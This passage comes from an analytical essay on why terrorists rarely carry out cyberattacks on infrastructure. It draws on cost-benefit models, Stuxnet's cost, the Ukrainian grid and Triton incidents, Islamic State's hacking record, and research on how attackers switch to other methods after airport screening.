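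V need not be money. A terrorist group wants fear and attention, and a government may want to delay a rival's weapons programme. The calculation helps show which facts would make an attack more or less likely, although putting such goals on one scale is artificial and few attackers do the arithmetic.

### Possible attacks that don't pay

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, used similar reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although so many are careless. They argued that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit across all of them, including the many who yield nothing. They questioned the usual assumption that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link, because far more people would be victims if that alone determined who was harmed.

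Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finding out a dog's name costs $1 in labour, that the name opens one account in 500, and that each opened account yields $100. A criminal who tried this on a million customers would spend $1 million to open 2,000 accounts and collect $200,000, a loss of $800,000. A neighbour who already knows the dog's name could still profit from the attack.

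A criminal can instead spend more effort on a few chosen victims. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that this is profitable only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and the criminal can tell who they are.

The argument applies only partly to terrorism. A terrorist cell does not need to make money, and a single success might be enough for it. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley also accepted that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in "high-assurance settings", which presumably include the controls of a nuclear plant. But terrorists also have limited people and money, so an attack can be possible for decades without anyone finding it worth the effort.

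### Pricing cyberterrorism

In *Bangs for the Buck* (2004), the political scientist Giampiero Giacomello imagined a terrorist group deciding whether to add cyberterrorism to its methods. He estimated that a cyber attack on a hydroelectric dam would cost $1.2 million to $1.3 million and might kill 50 to 100 people, while an attack on air traffic control would cost $2.5 million to $3 million and cause 250 to 500 casualties. He wrote that the dam attack would look like a good investment, except that a suicide bomber could cause about as many casualties for a fraction of the money.

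He found a similar gap in economic damage. A week-long regional blackout, caused by hackers and saboteurs working together, might cost $25 billion. Widespread attacks on places such as shopping centres and cinemas in several countries might cost ten times as much, because people would stop going out and spending.

These are guesses about events that have never happened, and the cost estimates assume that the attackers succeed. His broader conclusion, that terrorists would use the internet mainly to spread their beliefs, has held up better than any one figure could. Giacomello (2023), in *More Bucks, Still No Bangs?*, found that such forecasts had been accurate.

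Maura Conway built on his estimates in *Reality Check* (2014), comparing cyberterrorism with car bombing, which she chose because it is middling in cost and difficulty among kinds of terrorism. She gave four reasons why terrorists would prefer the car bomb.

Conway gave cost as the first reason such attacks are unlikely and complexity as the second, since few terrorists have the skills. Conway cited a study of 404 members of violent Islamist groups, only eight of whom were known to have trained in computing. A group could hire hackers, but it would have to trust strangers who might be informers, and it could not judge their skill.

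Her third reason was that hacking destroys little. She called Stuxnet the only cyber attack agreed to have caused physical destruction, which overlooks the Polish trams. She also pointed to the accidental blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most people stayed calm, and she quoted Giacomello's judgement that there were very few injuries or deaths. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, wrote that nobody died because of the outage. That is probably wrong, since Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. But those deaths were scattered and hard to see, so they would have spread less fear than a bomb that killed 90 people in one place.

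Conway's fourth reason was publicity. She argued that an attack that could pass for an accident is a failure for terrorists, and that a power cut offers little to film. She counted 881 English-language news items with "Stuxnet" in the headline and 2,482 with "Boston Marathon Bombing", although the bombing had happened only six months before her count.

This argument is the weakest of the four. Stuxnet's makers wanted nobody to notice it, so its coverage is a poor guide to how the press would treat an attack that the hackers boasted about. Hackers can evidently produce pictures and claim credit. Since Stuxnet, Predatory Sparrow has released footage of molten steel spilling in an Iranian mill, and someone has posted a video of the Norwegian dam's control screen.

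The Counter Extremism Project's *The Cyber Terrorism Risk* takes the opposite view, that cyber attacks suit terrorists because they are remote, anonymous and relatively cheap. That is true of the attacks it mentions first, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. But those attacks cause no physical harm, so their low cost is little evidence that poisoning a reservoir would also be cheap.

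### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet is the best-studied case of expensive sabotage, but estimates of its cost differ more than tenfold. Conway's chapter gives a total of millions to tens of millions of dollars, which includes about 10,000 hours of programming. That total looks too low, because a few pages earlier she says that a test plant with real uranium gas, only one part of the project, would cost tens of millions or more. Smythe gives $300 million over six years, and *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) quotes an estimate of "hundreds of millions of dollars" over two or three years. Neither suspected government has published a figure.

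In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University disputed the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. That belief is more plausible for data theft than for damage to machinery. In a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. Most of the attackers' money went on skilled people. The attackers needed to know how the plant ran as well as how its computers worked, and they could get much of that knowledge only through human spies.

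Other writers put the delay at one to two years or more, which would make Stuxnet a much better bargain. Malone (2012) estimated that it cost Iran about $7 for every dollar the attackers spent, in *Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, a master's thesis that Dorothy Denning supervised. The return depends heavily on what counts as Iran's loss, because centrifuges are fairly cheap to replace but years of lost enrichment would be expensive.

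Slayton also found that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than either spent on Stuxnet, so even a very expensive attack could be worthwhile. She therefore warned against complacency, because a determined enemy may be willing to pay. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), Brandon Valeriano, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected to building so much on a single example and called Stuxnet a likely outlier. Its target was unusually well protected and cut off from the internet, so Stuxnet's cost is nearer the top of the range than the middle.

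Terrorists work with far smaller sums. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, studied 40 jihadist cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 and estimated that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. The money came mostly from the members' own wages and savings. Half of the cells paid for everything themselves, and only one in four received money from an international group such as al-Qaeda.

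Such estimates leave out some costs. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted that a United Nations figure of $10,000 for the 2004 Madrid train bombings seemed to exclude living costs and training for more than twenty people. Stuxnet's estimates do include staff, so the comparison makes the cheap plots look somewhat cheaper than they were. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a fairer comparison because the usual estimate of their cost includes the hijackers' living expenses. In testimony to Congress, Levitt (2017) put that cost at about $500,000 and said that the planning took years. This amount is still less than half of Giacomello's estimate for the dam.

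### A comparison with numbers

The following example compares a cheap conventional attack with a months-long hack of a control system. All the numbers are invented except the first cost, which is the upper limit for most of the plots Oftedal studied.

A small cell is considering a conventional attack that costs $10,000 and has a 50 percent chance of success. The attackers have a 90 percent chance of being caught or killed, which their group counts as a $500,000 loss. Success is worth $2 million to the group. The expected net return is 0.5 × $2 million − $10,000 − 0.9 × $500,000, or $540,000.

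The hack needs four skilled people for nine months at $5,000 a month each, plus $70,000 for equipment and practice, for a total of $250,000. It has a 10 percent chance of causing serious physical harm. Since the attackers can work from abroad, their chance of capture is only 30 percent. If success is again worth $2 million, the net return is 0.1 × $2 million − $250,000 − 0.3 × $500,000, a loss of $200,000.

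The hack would be the better choice only if its result were worth $9.4 million to the group, or 4.7 times as much as the result of the conventional attack. The table shows how this multiple changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | How many times more the hack's result must be worth |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 |
| The hack costs nothing | 3.5 |
| The hack costs $1.25 million, as in Giacomello's dam scenario | 9.7 |
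| The hack has a 30 percent chance of success | 1.6 |
| The hack has a 50 percent chance of success | 0.9 |
| The group does not mind losing the attackers | 6.2 |
| The conventional attack has only a 20 percent chance of success | 2.0 |
| A conventional success is worth $10 million | 4.9 |

The chance of success matters more here than the budget. Even a free hack would have to achieve 3.5 times as much as the other attack, because it would fail nine times out of ten. If both were equally likely to succeed, the hack would be the better choice despite costing 25 times as much, because the attackers would get away more often. When the stakes are very high, the costs and risks matter little, and the required multiple approaches five, the ratio of the two chances of success.

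In the row where the conventional attack usually fails, the group does best to attempt neither attack if the two have equal value. Better policing of ordinary plots therefore makes hacking more attractive relative to a conventional attack, but hacking may still not be worthwhile.

The calculation also leaves out whether a group can raise $250,000. A cell funded by its members' wages cannot, however good the expected return, so budgets probably rule out long intrusions for most of the cells in Oftedal's study.

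The hardest number to estimate is how much more a hack would be worth to terrorists than a bombing. No recorded cyber attack on infrastructure has killed anyone, which suggests that a hack is worth less. But the first deadly terrorist hack would be news everywhere. John Rollins and Clay Wilson of the Congressional Research Service suggested in 2007 that even a marginally successful cyber attack on the United States might bring a group considerable publicity. Novelty could conceivably multiply the value of a hack by five, but only for the first one.

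### Terrorists, criminals and states

Terrorists therefore usually do better with a simpler attack. They need visible harm, and many expect to die or go to prison, so avoiding capture, the main advantage of working remotely, matters little to them. The multiple in the table rises from 4.7 to 6.2 when the attacker doesn't care about capture.

Criminals want payment and care about being caught. Destroying a pump earns them nothing, because victims pay to get something back. Disruption can also draw government attention, as it did in the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021. The company paid a gang called DarkSide 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, but petrol shortages caused by the attack brought in the White House. The gang announced that its goal was "to make money, and not creating problems for society", and promised to check its partners' targets in future.

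About a week after the attack, DarkSide told its partners that it was closing and that it had lost access to its servers and some of its money. Two of the main Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for ransomware. In June the US Justice Department seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, and in November the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders. The larger public effect had raised both q and L without raising the ransom.

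Ransomware gangs did not stay cautious for long. BlackMatter, which researchers believe included people from DarkSide, appeared within months and promised to leave critical infrastructure alone, but then attacked an American farm cooperative. In 2024 Change Healthcare's owner paid a $22 million ransom. Criminals seem to avoid attention only as long as they expect it to hurt them, and a payment that large can make up for a lot of risk.

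States can afford an attack like Stuxnet and can protect their hackers from arrest, but they risk retaliation by another state. Smythe counts 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 40 significantly degraded or sabotaged anything, and none caused a casualty. Valeriano also sees general restraint among states in cyberspace, and thinks the difficulty of coercing anyone by hacking explains more of it than the expense does.

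A government can also break into a network and keep its access for later use. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group working for China, had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies said the targets made little sense for spying, and judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt operational technology in a major crisis or war with the United States. China denied involvement.

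If the agencies are right, China had already done most of the work needed for an attack and was holding back. An attack in peacetime would have had a negative return. It would have gained little, invited retaliation, and used up the access, because defenders remove intruders they notice. In a war over Taiwan, the return could be large and positive, because China would face retaliation anyway and delaying American troops or supplies would be worth a great deal.

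*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that in fairly peaceful times hacking can relieve pressure, because it gives leaders a less threatening option than weapons that kill. In an acute crisis, it makes provocation and miscalculation more likely. The incident record fits this reasonably well, since Russia's blackouts in Ukraine and the American water attacks of 2026 came during wars. The attempt to wipe a Polish heating plant's computers in December 2025 fits less well, because Russia was not at war with Poland. The attackers either expected little retaliation or did not weigh the risk this way. States can also make retaliation less likely by acting through supposed activists, as Israel may have done in Khuzestan.

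### Cheap attacks on exposed controllers

Some attacks with physical effects are already cheap, which is the weak point of the cost argument. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers needed little more than a list of exposed controllers to cut off water in County Mayo, and the attackers of July 2026 often got in through weak or missing passwords. Stuxnet's price is not a useful guide to the cost of attacks like these.

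These attackers, like Herley's mass-market criminals, pay once for tools and servers, try them on thousands of devices and break into whichever ones they can. CyberAv3ngers prepared for 18 months. If that cost $1 million, which is only a guess, and the group was behind the July wave, it spent less than $10,000 on each of the more than 100 water systems it targeted. That is about what one of the plots Oftedal studied cost, but the result was a few hours of manual operation or a notice to boil water.

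Under the assumptions of the earlier example, such an attack looks surprisingly good for a terrorist cell. If it cost $10,000, with a 90 percent chance of some small effect and a 10 percent chance of capture, it would beat the conventional attack even if the group valued the result at only a third as much, about $670,000 instead of $2 million. Conway's arguments about cost and complexity are therefore much weaker for small attacks. Lack of publicity is no longer much of an obstacle either, since the American attacks led national news and drew a response from the president.

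Her third reason, destruction, remains. Nobody died in July 2026, and people in the affected towns mostly went on with their week. If terrorist groups place little value on an attack that hurts nobody, their absence from the record makes sense even at today's prices. Or they may have been slow to notice what Iran's hackers were doing, in which case terrorist attacks could appear in the record without anything becoming cheaper.

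Repeating a small attack does not make it a large one. Stopping pumps in a hundred towns would cause separate local nuisances, because each town has its own water tower and staff. To kill people, an attacker would have to get past the safeguards at a particular site, so forecasts of deadly attacks depend on the cost of doing so. AI may lower that cost, since skilled labour was Stuxnet's largest expense.

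## Why breaking in is not enough

Much of the skilled labour in an attack like Stuxnet goes into work after the break-in. An intruder who wants to cause lasting physical harm has to get into the network, learn how that particular plant works, then push the process into a dangerous state without triggering its protection systems, and do the damage before staff take over by hand. These steps need different skills, and someone who is very good at breaking into computers may have only one of them.

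### From the office network to the machinery

Gaining access takes ordinary hacking skill, which is the easiest of these skills to find. The Russian hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015 began in May 2014 by sending infected emails to energy companies. At least one recipient opened the attachment, even though the emails came from a Portuguese university's server and contained general information about Ukraine's railways, according to *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of why hacking disappoints the states that use it.

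A much larger campaign shows that hackers can gain wide access without any reported physical effects. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes charges against three officers of Russia's FSB. Between 2012 and 2014, they and others allegedly put malware on more than 17,000 devices, including controllers at energy companies. Later they allegedly sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people and got into the business network of a nuclear plant's operator in Kansas. That network had no direct connection to the plant's controls. The department described no outage or injury, but it said the access would have let Russia cause disruption later. The officers may therefore have held back, as China's hackers seem to have done.

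Learning how a plant works is harder than breaking in because no two plants are quite alike. A hacker who has broken into one company's email will find the next company's familiar. But a plant's controller may identify its valves and pumps only by number, and an intruder who can read its program may still not know what each number refers to or how much pressure a pipe can take.

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), coined the term "process comprehension" for this knowledge. They planned attacks on a small laboratory system with tanks, pumps and the kind of equipment real utilities use. No single source had enough information, so they had to piece together how the process worked from several. They argued that people usually gain such expertise by working in real facilities, and that an attacker would have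 to study each site separately, even when two water works were of the same kind. They thought an attacker without that detail was unlikely to achieve more than "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption".

Their paper is a worked example on the researchers' own equipment, so it does not measure how long a real attacker would need. Ukraine gives a better idea. Maschmeyer says the hackers there took about five months to get from the companies' office computers to the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. Green and colleagues also acknowledged that a simple attack might spread easily where an organisation uses the same device everywhere. Something like that happened to American water systems in July 2026, and it mostly caused the obvious kind of disruption.

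To change the process without tripping protection, an attacker needs to understand how the equipment fails and what its engineers did to prevent it. A data thief can delete the records of a break-in, but operators can see an overflowing tank or hear a damaged pump. The attacker must therefore either do the damage at once or show operators false readings while it builds up. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator with digital commands in a 2007 test, but they had chosen the machine and knew how it was protected.

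To keep a system down, an attacker has to anticipate how its operators will respond. Ransomware works because a hospital cannot easily do without its records for a month. Pumps and breakers, however, often have manual switches, and the operators know where they are. Ukrainian crews ended the 2015 blackout within hours by operating breakers by hand. To cause a longer outage, an attacker usually has to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace.

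### The Kyiv outage of 2016

The hackers behind the 2015 blackout seem to have tried to do that a year later. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, their malware opened the breakers at a transmission station north of Kyiv. This cut about 200 megawatts of power, enough for some 600,000 Ukrainian households by Maschmeyer's estimate. Staff switched to manual control and restored all power within 75 minutes. The attackers had spent another year on more advanced tools, but the outage was much shorter than in 2015.

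Joe Slowik, the threat researcher who later blamed the Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota attacks, proposed an explanation in 2019. He was then at Dragos, which had obtained the grid operator's network logs from a government body it would not name. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) describes the attack as Dragos reconstructed it. After causing the blackout, the attackers wiped the station's computers and then tried to disable four protective relays, which cut off the current when it becomes dangerous.

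Slowik concluded that the attackers intended the blackout as only the first step. Crews would hurry to turn the power back on, unaware that the protection was gone, and a surge could then wreck a transformer or a power line. That might have injured workers and left customers without power for weeks or months.

The attack on the relays failed because the malware sent its instructions to the wrong network addresses, probably through a setup mistake. The attackers also reached fewer control systems than they had intended, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. They may also have been too slow, since they wiped the computers about an hour after the blackout began, and power was fully restored about fifteen minutes later. Slowik himself doubted that a successful attack on the relays would necessarily have caused damage, because a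 grid has other safeguards.

This account of the attackers' aim is inferred from their actions, and outsiders cannot easily check it without the logs. Slowik's explanation still fits the evidence better than that of a Ukrainian official, who told Maschmeyer that the purpose was probably to cause distress shortly before Christmas. It is hard to see why attackers who only wanted to frighten people would try to disable protective relays, which the public would never notice.

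### How a safety system exposed its attackers

In 2017 hackers used malware that researchers call Triton to get into the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The intrusion could have killed people. US prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute tied to Russia's defence ministry, with taking part. They allege that the malware was meant to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal.

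Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut down the refinery twice. Giles (2019) reported in MIT Technology Review that staff attributed the first shutdown, in June, to a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the second, in August. On the evening of the August shutdown, the control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the safety controllers had stopped the process because a check on their own code had failed.

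Engineers design safety equipment to stop the plant if the equipment fails, so a bug in the attackers' code was more likely to cause a shutdown than an explosion. Disabling the safety system removes a defence, but an intruder must still make the process dangerous, and no investigator has publicly shown that the attackers were ready to do that.

Luck played a part too. The hackers stayed in the system for about two months after the June shutdown because nobody suspected them. With better code they might have stayed until they could cause an accident. Sergio Caltagirone, then head of threat intelligence at Dragos, described this attack and the one in Kyiv as showing "pretty significant disregard for human life."

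Prosecutors also allege that the group researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried and failed to break into the company that owned them. These are allegations, and Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted. If the allegations are true, a state institute's hackers failed at the safety system in one country and could not complete the initial break-in in another.

Adding Petro Rabigh and the 2016 Kyiv outage to the earlier tally would raise the number of incidents linked to states from nine to eleven, still with no reported deaths.

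### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, a researcher at the Swiss university ETH Zürich, thinks that such failures are typical of hacking. He compares it with older forms of subversion, in which spies got inside an organisation and turned it against its owners. Both depend on staying hidden inside a system that somebody else designed. He argues that this forces attackers to trade three things against one another:

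- Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- Intensity combines the severity of the effect with the number of targets.
- Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of tampering with it.

Hackers in a hurry have less time to study a system, so they make more mistakes. If they attack more systems, or more sensitive ones, somebody is more likely to notice. Working carefully takes longer, which gives defenders more time to find them. Hackers also cannot use force against a program, whereas a spy whose plan fails can blackmail someone or force open a door.

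Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine, all probably carried out by Russian military intelligence. He used leaked emails, technical reports and interviews with 23 people in Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Result | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 months | Computers down for hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Manual control |
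| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Wrong addresses, manual control |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Huge damage to data worldwide | The malware spread far beyond Ukraine |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Small, contained disruption | Few targets |

The pattern fits his argument fairly well. The quick attack on the election commission failed because the hackers had overlooked the backups, and the two power attacks took far longer. Even those depended on luck, since all the companies hit in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier but none acted on it.

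But the sample is five operations by one country against another. Maschmeyer also rates the 2016 grid attack as more intense than the 2015 attack because of what it might have done, although it did less. And he allows for exceptions when hackers are both exceptionally skilled and lucky, which makes the theory harder to refute.

Jason Healey, who had audited the 2001 forecasts, objected to the conclusion that cyber operations are of limited use, arguing in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that it left out several key factors. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer accepted that such operations could serve many purposes but maintained that they become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

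His theory is about states. A terrorist group that wants to kill at random can give up some control over the consequences, since it may not mind if the damage spreads. But it still needs control of the machinery to cause any damage, and it has to hide from the police throughout its preparation. The officers who spent 19 months on the Ukrainian grid worked for a government that protected them, while a cell in Europe or America would risk arrest every day.

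### What Islamic State's hackers achieved

Islamic State had the best chance of any terrorist group to acquire these skills. At its height in the mid-2010s it had money, territory and tens of thousands of foreign recruits. But its supporters' hacking was much less impressive than its online propaganda, which persuaded many people that the group was good with computers.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point described the best-documented case in a 2019 article on Islamic State's hackers. Ardit Ferizi, a computer science student from Kosovo living in Malaysia, led a group that had broken into more than 20,000 websites. In June 2015 he broke into an Illinois company's server and took the records of about 100,000 customers. He picked out 1,351 people with government or military email addresses and sent their details to Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined Islamic State in Syria.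 In August Hussain published the details as a list of people to kill.

Ferizi was careless. He left an account with his group's initials on the company's server and used the same internet connection for the theft and for his Facebook, Twitter and Skype accounts. American forces killed Hussain that month, and Malaysian police arrested Ferizi in September. He later pleaded guilty in the United States.

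Most of the group's other lists required less skill. In March 2015, Hussain had compiled a list of about 100 members of the US military from public sources and a paid address service. Supporters published at least 19 lists between then and June 2016. The lists must have terrified the people on them, and a Virginia man who supported the group probably drove past some of their homes, according to investigators. But most of the people prosecuted in the United States had reposted a list, and few had tried to act on one.

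Supporters also defaced websites and took over social media accounts, including those of US Central Command. A much more serious attack, on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, at first appeared to be their work, but French investigators later attributed it to Russian hackers, War on the Rocks reported.

American officials reached a similar judgement. Nicholas Rasmussen, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center until late 2017, said in Defense One's *Why Haven't Terrorists Hit the US with a Devastating Cyber Attack?* (2018) that the group seemed limited to "the low-end stuff". He said he found it increasingly hard to understand why terrorists had not caught up with states. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, doubted that the group would have held back a truly destructive cyber weapon if it had one.

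The West Point study drew on American prosecutions, and police are more likely to catch careless hackers than careful ones. That bias matters less for attacks on power or water, which would have been noticeable whoever carried them out. The study also cites research showing that few of these groups had explicitly said they intended to attack critical infrastructure with computers. Their record may therefore reflect a lack of interest as well as a lack of skill.

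### Violent people and technical people

Several writers have tried to explain why so few people have both the skill and the will. Robert Graham, the security researcher who mocked the experts' warnings, suggested on Errata Security that terrorism attracts violent people more than it makes people violent, and that these people enjoy learning to shoot and set off bombs but not to use a computer properly. He also pointed to the job market. Many break-ins need little more than a deceptive email, but causing a blackout takes rarer skills, and people who acquire them usually find well-paid technical work and have less time for a cause.

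He thought a single power company would be fairly easy to hack. But the American grid consists of about 10,000 companies, so causing a large blackout would take a long campaign against many of them, and somebody would probably notice before it was finished.

The Danish researcher Jeppe Teglskov Jacobsen made a related argument in *Cyberterrorism: Four Reasons for Its Absence – So Far* (*Perspectives on Terrorism*, 2022). He accepted the familiar explanations that destructive hacks are difficult and uncertain and rarely produce spectacular pictures. But he thought these were not enough, because some frightening attacks would not need great skill, so he added two more explanations.

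Jacobsen argues that people usually learn violence physically, by imitating other violent people and handling their weapons. Hackers spend hours staring at code and get their thrill from solving a puzzle and getting into a system, so the two kinds of training produce different people.

The other is social. Conspirators have to trust one another, and trust is hard to build online, where a new friend may be an informer. In an earlier article, *Terrorism in cyberspace*, Jacobsen looked at Sunni extremists, the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik and the hacker movement Anonymous, and found that the anonymity of the internet creates mistrust and splits groups apart. This makes it harder for terrorists to find the hackers they lack.

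The trust argument is the more convincing of the two. It explains why a group that needs a hacker, an engineer and someone who knows the plant would struggle to assemble them, especially when police pose as recruits. But a lack of trust does not always prevent cooperation. Ferizi met his Islamic State contacts on Twitter and sent them stolen data within about two months.

The argument about the body is hard to test, and some people do move from hacking to terrorism. Hussain had belonged to a politically motivated hacking group before he went to Syria and directed attacks on people in the West. Rajib Karim, a British Airways computer specialist whom a London court convicted in 2011, had offered to disrupt the airline's systems for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. He had at least some of the skill to do it, but his contact there, the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki, was more interested in getting a bomb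 onto a flight to the United States.

Jacobsen expects a future cyberterrorist to be a solitary figure like the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who mailed homemade bombs for 17 years and killed three people. Such a person would learn alone and not be drawn to the violent style of jihadists or the far right. A loner would avoid the trust problem but would have to master every stage of the attack. The closest known case is Vitek Boden, who released the sewage at Maroochy and knew the pumping stations from his old job. An insider like him with a political motive would skip much of the work that stops outsiders.

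The security writer Bruce Schneier thought Graham and the journalists had missed the main reason, which is that there are very few terrorists and even fewer organised ones (*What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*, 2018). There had been no second attack on the scale of 11 September by any means, so the lack of one by computer needed no special explanation. He expected cyberterrorism to happen eventually but not to become a favourite method.

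Schneier's point explains the absence of a catastrophe better than the absence of small attacks. Terrorists have carried out many thousands of bombings and shootings since 2001, most of them far smaller than the September 11 attacks. If even one in a thousand had involved hacking a pump or a breaker, there would be several cases on record. So something else must also steer terrorists away from hacking.

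### The engineers among the jihadists

The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, whose study Maura Conway used in her comparison with car bombs, found that engineers were overrepresented among jihadists. This counts against the idea that violent people and technical people are mostly different people. Of the 178 jihadists in their sample whose university subject they could establish, 78, or 44 percent, had studied engineering, far above the share of engineers in the countries they came from. Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, had studied electrical engineering in Wales. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September, had a degree in mechanical engineering.

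This seriously weakens the broad version of Graham's claim, since a technical education evidently does not keep people out of terrorism. The narrower version is more plausible because, as Conway pointed out, hardly anyone in the sample had trained in computing. The groups attracted people who could build things, but few who were likely to know how to break into a network.

Gambetta and Hertog also doubted that the groups had recruited engineers for their technical skills. They pointed instead to the way of thinking of people the profession may attract, and to graduates' disappointment with their careers. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, was an exception. That fits Graham's remark about employment, which may apply even more to programmers because they can more easily sell their skills from anywhere.

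Knowledge of industrial processes is generally scarcer than hacking skill, but among jihadists hacking skill may have been scarcer. A chemical or electrical engineer is closer to understanding a refinery or a substation than a hacker who defaces websites. Islamic State held dams and power stations in Syria and Iraq and needed engineers to run them.

Such a person would still have to learn how the particular target works, but the group would not be starting from nothing. It could have paired its engineers with a hacker like Ferizi, whom it already knew, though there is no public evidence that it did. Lack of skill is a good explanation for why terrorists have not caused a long blackout or blown up a refinery, since Russian state hackers failed at similar things, but it is a weaker explanation for why they have not attempted something small.

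## Why attackers chose simpler weapons

Terrorists who could never wreck a refinery might still have managed to hack a village pump. One reason they haven't may be that cars, rifles and fire were easier to use. Economists call this substitution: an attacker switches to another weapon or target that gives a similar result more cheaply or reliably. Here the claim is that terrorists compare the means within their reach and find hacking the worse option, not that they gave up hacking for cars, since they had never hacked pumps.

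### What metal detectors did to hijacking

The classic evidence comes from airports. Hijackers seized 303 airliners worldwide between 1968 and 1972, according to *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, a Mineta Transportation Institute study by Jenkins and Butterworth (2025). At the time, anyone with a ticket could board without a search. On 5 January 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and other countries soon followed.

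The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler wanted to know whether this had reduced terrorism or only changed it. Enders told the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that they expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as businesses do. If one kind of attack required more resources than before, groups would move to similar kinds. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tested this using quarterly counts of each kind of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988.

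Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, uses one equation for each kind of attack. Simplified to hijackings (H) and other hostage-takings (K), the equation for hijackings in quarter t is:

H(t) = a + b × H(t−1) + c × K(t−1) + d × M(t) + error

The b and c terms account for the previous quarter's attacks. M is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterwards, so d estimates the immediate change in hijackings when screening began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.5, c is 0 and d is −7. Hijackings are then 7 below their old level in the first quarter and 10.5 below it in the second, and they eventually settle 14 below it, because half of each quarter's fall carries over into the next. Other hostage-takings have an equation of the same form. If the coefficient on M is positive there, they rose when screening began, which is the sign that attackers substituted them for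 hijackings.

*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that airport metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but attackers murdered more diplomats and soldiers who had left their secured compounds.

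The method can show that one kind of attack rose and another fell when the policy changed, but not that the same people switched. It also attributes to metal detectors the effects of any other lasting change that began in early 1973. That February, the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination of hijackers, signed an agreement against hijacking. Hijacking had also become more dangerous for the hijackers. Jenkins and Butterworth found that none died in 1968 or 1969, but 21 out of 120 died in 1972.

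Later research supports the general pattern but makes the exact numbers seem less certain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates evidence on crime policies, summarises a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. The review found that hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7, with no statistically significant change in terrorism overall. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not five independent confirmations.

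Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) pose a more serious challenge in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. They studied 828 hijacking attempts before 1986 and measured how policies changed the time between attempts. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced attempts overall. But when the researchers separated hijackers by motive, they found that the policies had significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists, such as people who wanted a ride to Cuba, and had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists.

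If terrorists kept trying to hijack planes, most of the extra kidnappings can't have come from hijackers switching methods. The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove there was none, and the two teams counted different sets of events. Still, it seems safer to conclude that terrorists respond to obstacles to some degree than that they replaced hijackings with kidnappings nearly one for one.

The argument about hacking depends only on that weaker conclusion. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains that defensive measures work by increasing the resources an attack requires or lowering its chance of success. Airport screening did both to hijacking, but until 2016 hardly anyone had taken such measures against driving into a crowd.

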